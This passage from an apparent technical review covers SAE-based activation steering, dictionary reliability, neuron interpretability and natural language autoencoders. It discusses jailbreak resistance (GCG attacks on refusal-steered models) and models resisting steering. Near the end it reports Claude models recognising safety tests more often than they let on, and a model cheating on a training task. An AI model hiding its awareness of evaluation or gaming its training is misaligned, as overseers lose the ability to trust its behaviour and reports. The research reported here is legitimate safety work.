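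Another approach is to correct the steering vector. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* mentions SAE-TS, a 2024 method that uses a linear approximation to reduce the side effects of steering on individual features.

### Steering several features weakly

O'Brien and colleagues also clamped two refusal features, 20528 and 22373, to low values at the same time and tested the model against GCG, an automated attack that adds an optimised string of tokens to a harmful request. With both features clamped at 4, the attack's success rate fell from 53.8% to 13.0%, and at 6 it fell to 3.3%.

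The two features together did far more damage at 12, which weakens the apparent case for spreading the steering over several features. The table compares these settings by the estimated length of the added vector, assuming that the features are inactive beforehand and that their directions are at right angles.

| Features and clamp value | Length of added vector | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
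| Unsteered | 0 | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Both at 4 | 5.7 | 65.8% | 84.5% |
| Both at 6 | 8.5 | 61.7% | 81.7% |
| 22373 at 10 | 10 | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| 22373 at 12 | 12 | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| 20528 at 12 | 12 | 57.5% | 76.9% |
| Both at 12 | 17 | 26.0% | 8.3% |

If steering on feature 20528 alone is excluded, MMLU accuracy falls steadily as the steering vector gets longer, whether the vector comes from one feature or two. The benefit of the weak settings may therefore come mostly from the shorter vector. The choice of feature also matters, because at the same length of 12, feature 20528 did much less damage than 22373. With 20528, the model refused only 19.5% of safe Wild Guard requests, compared with 68.4% with 22373, while refusals of unsafe requests still rose to 79.1%. Feature 20528 would be the better choice for many uses, though a search for the strongest effect would not select it.

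O'Brien and colleagues optimised the GCG attack strings against models without steering, so an attacker who could run the steered model might find strings that still work.

### When a model corrects itself

Some models partly undo the steering as they write. Louapre's Llama sometimes claimed to be the Eiffel Tower and then retracted the claim. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They asked five models to explain everyday and technical topics while steering on an unrelated feature. A judge model split each answer into attempts wherever the steered model explicitly started again, and scored each attempt out of 100. They adjusted the steering strength for each feature so that first attempts scored about 30.

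In one example, Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain how to calculate probability while a feature for body positions was amplified. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then said "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75.

Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of steered answers, and in 3.8% the last attempt was better than the first. The four smaller models, from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, improved in fewer than 1% of answers. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 answers. The difference between models could be due to size, architecture or training. The measure misses returns to the topic that are not stated explicitly in the answer.

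A control experiment showed that reading its own irrelevant text is enough to make the model restart its answer, so it may not be detecting the interference with its activations. McKenzie and colleagues gave the same model, without steering, the beginnings of steered answers that had gone off topic. The unsteered model restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% for the steered model in the matched comparison. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, but only about half of the steered model's.

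After a restart, the model has to stay on topic while the steering continues. For 447 corrected answers, the researchers compared the text after the correction with two other steered texts, one with no special beginning and one that continued an on-topic passage as long as the corrected text. Relevance scores averaged 8.7 with no special beginning, 30.4 after the on-topic passage and 54.5 for the corrected text, so on-topic context accounts for about half of the recovery. The rest may come from the words of the correction being especially helpful context, or from some internal process that resists the steering.

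Twenty-six features seem to contribute to the restarts. Setting them to zero reduced the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%, while removing random features with similar activity didn't reduce successful corrections. But only about half of the 26 were more active on off-topic text, so McKenzie and colleagues don't claim to have found a dedicated monitoring mechanism.

The dictionary for the 70B model was trained at layer 50, but the researchers steered at layer 33 because that gave better results. The feature directions may not have the same meaning at layer 33. Steering with vectors computed from Wikipedia text gave a similar rate of successful corrections, 3.6%, so the effect doesn't depend on these particular features.

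Prompting has a much larger effect on restarts than removing features does. The 70B model restarted in 31.7% of answers when its prompt told it to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts, but the corrections were no more likely to succeed.

McKenzie and colleagues point out that such resistance could protect a model from tampering with its activations, but could also interfere with steering meant to make it safer. They steered only towards irrelevant topics, so it isn't known whether models also resist steering on features for honesty or refusal.

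## What dictionaries miss, and how stable their features are

Every feature comes from one training run of one SAE, although steering experiments take the feature as given. Training the SAE again with a different width or different random starting weights produces a different list of features, and no list covers everything in the activations. When steering fails, the cause may therefore be a problem with the dictionary.

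### Missing content

The reconstruction error can be large. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 4,096 features at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The features explained 54% of the variance at an L0 of 20 and 70% at an L0 of 160. Most released dictionaries are much wider, which helps, but they still leave out some useful information. Probes that Google DeepMind trained to detect harmful requests did worse on an SAE's reconstructions than on the original activations.

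Adding the error back during steering keeps this content, including any part you meant to remove. If the error contains some of the information about a bridge, setting the bridge feature to zero leaves that information in place. The model may then keep mentioning the bridge even though the feature mattered.

Some concepts have no feature. The training loss is an average over tokens, so a concept that appears once in a million tokens barely affects it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) studied this with artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. In the more realistic of their two settings, the most common directions appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. They trained four kinds of SAE with the correct number of features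 (3,200) and the correct L0 (20).

The TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs all explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the true directions, but the other three recovered only 7–9%, and almost all of those were among the most common. An SAE can miss most directions and still explain most of the variance because a few directions account for most of the activity. Based on the frequencies in the experiment, the most common 9% of directions produce about 59% of it.

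Three of the four SAEs failed even when all the directions were equally common. They recovered almost none of the directions but still explained about 67% of the variance, while TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's hard limit on active features leaves less room for alternative solutions. The directions in their test appear independently of each other, unlike concepts in real text, so the percentages aren't estimates for a release such as Gemma Scope. But the results are a good reason not to treat explained variance as a measure of how many concepts a dictionary has found.

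An SAE can also neglect a concept because the activations along its direction are small. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, examined SAEs trained close to a model's output, where the final weight matrix stretches some directions far more than others. If it stretches one direction by 100 and another by 1, equal errors before the stretching produce 10,000 times as much squared error in the first direction as in the second.

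In one set of artificial data, undoing the stretching before training raised the average cosine similarity between the learned and true directions from 0.506 to 0.913. In another, where the true directions belonged to the stretched space, the same step lowered the similarity from 0.836 to 0.482. Nobody knows which case is closer to a real language model, so there is no generally correct scaling.

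If you know which concept you want, you can usually work around a missing feature by trying a wider dictionary, trying one trained on text where the concept is common, or computing a difference in means from labelled examples. An auditor looking for unknown problems is worse off, because the dictionary doesn't show what it is missing. Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, has raised the possibility that much of a network is "effectively unobservable dark matter" (quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*).

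### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting is the division of a concept among several features of a wide dictionary. If you turn off only one of the five coffee features in a layer of Llama Scope, the other four can still represent coffee.

Absorption is harder to notice. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a general feature for words that start with L and a specific feature for the token "lion". Both should be active on "lion", but the general one may stay off.

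The sparsity term in the loss explains why. Suppose "starts with L" has the direction (1, 0), "lion" has the direction (0, 1), and the activation on the word "lion" is (1, 1). Rebuilding it takes two active features. If the lion feature learns the direction (0.71, 0.71), it can rebuild the activation alone with a value of 1.41. It has then absorbed the first letter, and the "starts with L" feature is no longer needed on this word. That feature's top examples might be "lamp", "letter" and "lunch", which all fit its label, so reading them wouldn't reveal that it is inactive on "lion".

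If you set the general feature to zero to remove information about the first letter, nothing changes on "lion", because the feature's value there is already zero. Subtracting the direction (1, 0) does work, turning (1, 1) into (0, 1), but it also pushes words that don't start with L the wrong way. Similarly, if a more specific feature, say for tax fraud, had absorbed some of the cases of a deception feature, you could turn the deception feature off and still get deceptive tax advice.

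SAEBench includes a test for absorption. Narayanaswamy and colleagues used it on Matryoshka SAEs, which already reduce absorption. They tried to reduce it further by replacing 30% of the tokens in the training text with "..." before running the language model. This changes the activations of the surrounding tokens and breaks up some of the regular combinations that encourage absorption. A higher score in the table means less absorption.

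| L0 | Pythia-160M, ordinary text | Pythia-160M, masked text | Gemma 2 2B, ordinary text | Gemma 2 2B, masked text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86.1 | 88.5 | 90.8 | 94.6 |
| 40 | 91.6 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 98.8 |
| 80 | 94.7 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 97.3 |
| 160 | 97.4 | 98.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |

Masking helped most at the lowest L0, where it reduced explained variance by at most about one percentage point. On Gemma, it made absorption slightly worse at the two higher settings. The choice of L0 made more difference than masking. This is a reason against using the sparsest dictionary to look for a general feature when a release offers several levels of sparsity.

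With an existing dictionary, you can check for both problems by running varied examples of the concept through the encoder and looking for ones where the feature is inactive. Other features that are active on those examples may represent the missing part of the concept. You can then turn them off along with the first feature, but this causes more side effects.

### A different seed, a different dictionary

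SAE training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. If SAEs only found features that already existed in the model, the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training two SAEs with different seeds on the same MLP of Pythia-160M, a small model. Each SAE had 32,768 features, and both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

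Two dictionaries may contain the same features in a different order, so the researchers used an algorithm that pairs their features one-to-one to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by direction gave it the same partner, both with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features met this standard. Across nine dictionaries trained with different random seeds, about 35% of an average dictionary's features had no match in any of the other eight. For two dictionaries of 131K features trained on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, the shared fraction was 30%.

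Many of the unshared features have good labels. One is active on "the" and other common words in legal text such as disclaimers and court documents, and its label scored 0.91 on detection. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary is active on punctuation and short connecting words, and the cosine similarity between the two is only 0.27. Shared features had better labels on average, but a good label does not guarantee that a second training run would produce the same feature.

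Features overlapped less in wider dictionaries and in TopK SAEs with a higher k, and more after longer training. The older ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used that design and smaller dictionaries, had found that more than 90% of features were shared. Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so agreement between two Gemma Scope dictionaries is weaker evidence than agreement between dictionaries from different groups.

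A successful steering experiment remains valid even if its feature is missing from another dictionary, because the vector had its effect however you found it. Instability does undermine the further claim that the feature is the model's own unit for the concept. It also means that finding a usable feature for your concept in a given release depends partly on luck.

A feature that two dictionaries share may still steer the model differently depending on which dictionary's direction is used. If the two directions are unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.7, each has a component of length about 0.7 at right angles to the other, and that component could have its own effects.

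Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete list of the features a model uses. Leask and colleagues had similarly argued that SAEs don't find "canonical units of analysis". They found that features change with the size of the dictionary, and that a second SAE trained on those features, called a meta-SAE, could break them down into more specific ones. On this view, no single width gives the right features, and the choice of width depends on the purpose.

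The most detailed response to the seed problem is *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026). They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on the residual stream of GPT-2, and measured how often each feature in one SAE reappeared in the other 95. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. They call a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

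Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing unstable ones, even though the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. They chose this ratio to make the comparison fair, because unstable features are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones.

Stable and unstable features also respond to different things. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the unstable features' labels and 11% of the stable ones', while "phrase" appears in 4% of the unstable features' labels and 32% of the stable ones'. GPT-5 identified a feature's group from its label alone with 88% accuracy. A feature like Llama Scope's "coff", which is active on both coffee and coffins, would therefore be a likely candidate for the unstable group.

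Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different runs lie in much the same region of activation space. Suppose a region has three dimensions, and one SAE learns a feature along each axis. Another SAE might learn the direction (0.58, 0.58, 0.58), which lies entirely in that region but fails the 0.7 test because its cosine similarity with each of the three features is only 0.58. So different runs may cover the same region but divide it up differently.

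This is only partly reassuring, because the region is still far too large to identify a concept. Its effective dimension is 59–65% of the whole space, measurably lower than the roughly 80% for the stable features.

The researchers also pooled features from SAEs trained in several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 features most likely to reappear, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary and contained more stable features. Other researchers have reported that features are more consistent when they are tied to typical activations, or when they are put in a fixed order, much as in Matryoshka training.

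The easiest check for users of a released dictionary is to look for the feature in a dictionary that another group trained at the same place in the same model. After converting both dictionaries to the same scale, you can compute the cosine similarity between your feature's direction and every direction in the other dictionary. If you find a close match, you can steer with it too and compare the results.

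### Partly random dictionaries

Good scores don't necessarily mean that an SAE has learned much about the model. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by training SAEs with some of their weights held at or near random values. They used 73,728 features at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B for the main experiments and compared three versions with ordinary SAEs:

- **Frozen decoder:** the feature directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder and biases learn.
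- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that detect each feature stay random, and the SAE learns the thresholds and directions.

The soft-frozen version did nearly as well as an ordinary SAE. At an L0 of 160, a JumpReLU SAE explained 85% of the variance, and its soft-frozen counterpart explained 79%. For BatchTopK, the average label score was 0.90 for the ordinary SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Labels of soft-frozen and frozen-encoder features included meaningful concepts such as future deadlines, measurements and kindness.

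The researchers also measured how well a single feature could classify text by topics such as profession or sentiment. At an L0 of 225, the ordinary and frozen-decoder BatchTopK SAEs both scored 0.70, and the frozen-encoder version scored 0.65. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match almost any category by chance.

A fourth test, RAVEL, measures whether changing feature values can edit one fact and leave others alone. For example, it copies some of the values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French. Ordinary SAEs scored 0.72–0.74, frozen decoders 0.57–0.62 and frozen encoders 0.63. The soft-frozen version reached 0.78 at an L0 of 320.

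These results are less damaging than they seem, because "soft-frozen" directions can still learn a lot. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can also have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to a new, learned direction. That is large, since two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. The fully frozen versions are a better comparison, and they explained only 58–60% of the variance and did clearly worse on RAVEL.

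But an SAE with a frozen random decoder shows why a feature's label can be a bad guide to steering. The encoder can still learn when to use each direction, so a feature can be active on a recognisable kind of text even though its steering direction is a random vector. Other work has produced plausible labels for SAEs trained on the activations of untrained language models.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They suggest that anyone proposing a new design should show that it clearly beats the frozen versions. A steering experiment with random directions as a control already includes a version of this test. RAVEL is less informative about single features because it trains a mask that selects which of the many feature values to copy.

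### Concepts with more than one dimension

In 2024, Engels and colleagues argued that a single direction can't represent some concepts. The best-known example is the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle.

Suppose Monday is at (1, 0) and the other days follow in equal steps around the circle, with Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43) and Friday at (−0.90, −0.43). Adding (−0.38, 0.78) to Monday gives Tuesday. Adding the same vector to Thursday gives (−1.28, 1.21) instead of Friday. That point is outside the circle and still closer in direction to Thursday than to any other day. Moving every day forward by one requires a rotation, which adding a fixed vector cannot produce.

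An SAE can still cover the circle with several features, each active on part of it. Steering towards a single day may then work well, while steering towards "one day later" doesn't. A circle can also be divided in many equally good ways, so training runs with different seeds may well produce different divisions. This is one explanation for unstable features, and Gerasimov and colleagues cite a geometric argument for it by Bhalla and colleagues.

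One response is to look for small subspaces instead of single directions. Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer Dan Balsam, describes a method that finds them without labelled examples. In vision models, it represents a rabbit with a few dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another. Steering in such a subspace would mean choosing a point in it as well as a strength. Balsam doesn't expect one tool to replace the others. He would use something like this method for the residual stream and a decomposition of the weights for attention. He thinks MLPs are fairly sparse and tractable as they are.

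### Goodfire's case for neurons

The last of those opinions challenges the original reason for SAEs, which was that single neurons are too hard to read. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped establish the older view by co-authoring a 2020 paper that featured an image-model neuron responding to both cats and cars. He now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape, which a cat's face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table, and that round shapes inhibit it.

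Cammarata thinks such mixtures arise because a neuron starts by detecting one thing and then comes to detect related things. One neuron in a language model detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded to "pr", some Bengali text and a set of encoded web addresses. The Bengali text and the decoded addresses also contained "pr".

A neuron in Qwen3-32B can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each of these two ends is called a "pole". From a preliminary audit of the model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He also returned to GPT-2 XL, where a 2023 project of his at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons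 have one main meaning.

The technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed on 10 November. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) asked three questions about the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model.

They first tested whether the model depends on only a few strong activations at a time. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on each forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

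They then asked how many functions a neuron has. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons it affected, then grouped the activations by these connections. Most neurons had a single group, or one group with much larger effects than the others. Under this method, activations on two kinds of text can count as one function even if the texts look unrelated to a reader.

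Finally, they had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions, then tested how well the descriptions predicted the activations. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Substituting predicted values for the true ones where the neuron was strongly active repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection.

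The 95% comes from an easy test, because even a vague description such as "legal language" separates legal passages from random ones. Near misses, such as "coffin" for a coffee feature, would be harder to rule out. Writing new text that strongly activates a neuron is more impressive, since a description that only fits the stored examples wouldn't be enough. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

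An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" thought people might remember the October essay as "a major moment in scientific history". Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks the essay's definition of a single meaning is too loose, and that several of its examples still mix meanings. He also worries that understanding part of what each neuron does can't guarantee a complete picture, because neurons with harmless descriptions could together do something harmful.

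Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the debate on his blog thezvi, considers the work solid but in some ways overstated. He points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures come from different models, so the rise isn't a like-for-like comparison. The new result for GPT-2 XL suggests that better tools account for much of the change.

For steering, neurons would avoid several of the problems with dictionaries. An MLP's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions, apart from any fixed bias:

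output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Here a is a neuron's activation and v is the vector of weights through which it writes to the residual stream. This approach has no reconstruction error, and the list doesn't depend on an SAE seed. You can clamp a neuron the same way you clamp a feature.

Splitting is also a problem with neurons. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron for the sense of righteousness when a bargain purchase works better than the expensive alternative. If many neurons are that specific, a broad concept such as honesty could involve very many of them. Cammarata expects "deception" to break up into smaller parts. Neurons also cover only what the MLPs write, so they leave out attention's contribution. And a neuron with an accurate description may still steer badly, for the same reasons as a feature with an accurate label.

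### Describing activations in sentences

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, from May 2026, use text as the intermediate code instead of an SAE's list of feature values. A sentence can describe a combination of concepts for which no dictionary has a feature, and nobody has to label it afterwards.

Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders on its own models. According to Menéame's *Autocodificadores del Lenguaje Natural*, a Spanish-language summary, the results suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview recognised safety tests more often than their answers indicated. Anthropic also used the method to examine a case where Mythos Preview cheated on a training task. Neuronpedia hosts an interactive version.

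A fluent description of an activation is easier to believe than a list of feature values, but it needs at least as much checking, because the system that writes it could add plausible details that aren't in the activation, and a reader would have no obvious way to notice. A description also doesn't provide a steering vector, so testing whether a model's suspicion that it is being evaluated affects its answers would still require getting one from another method.
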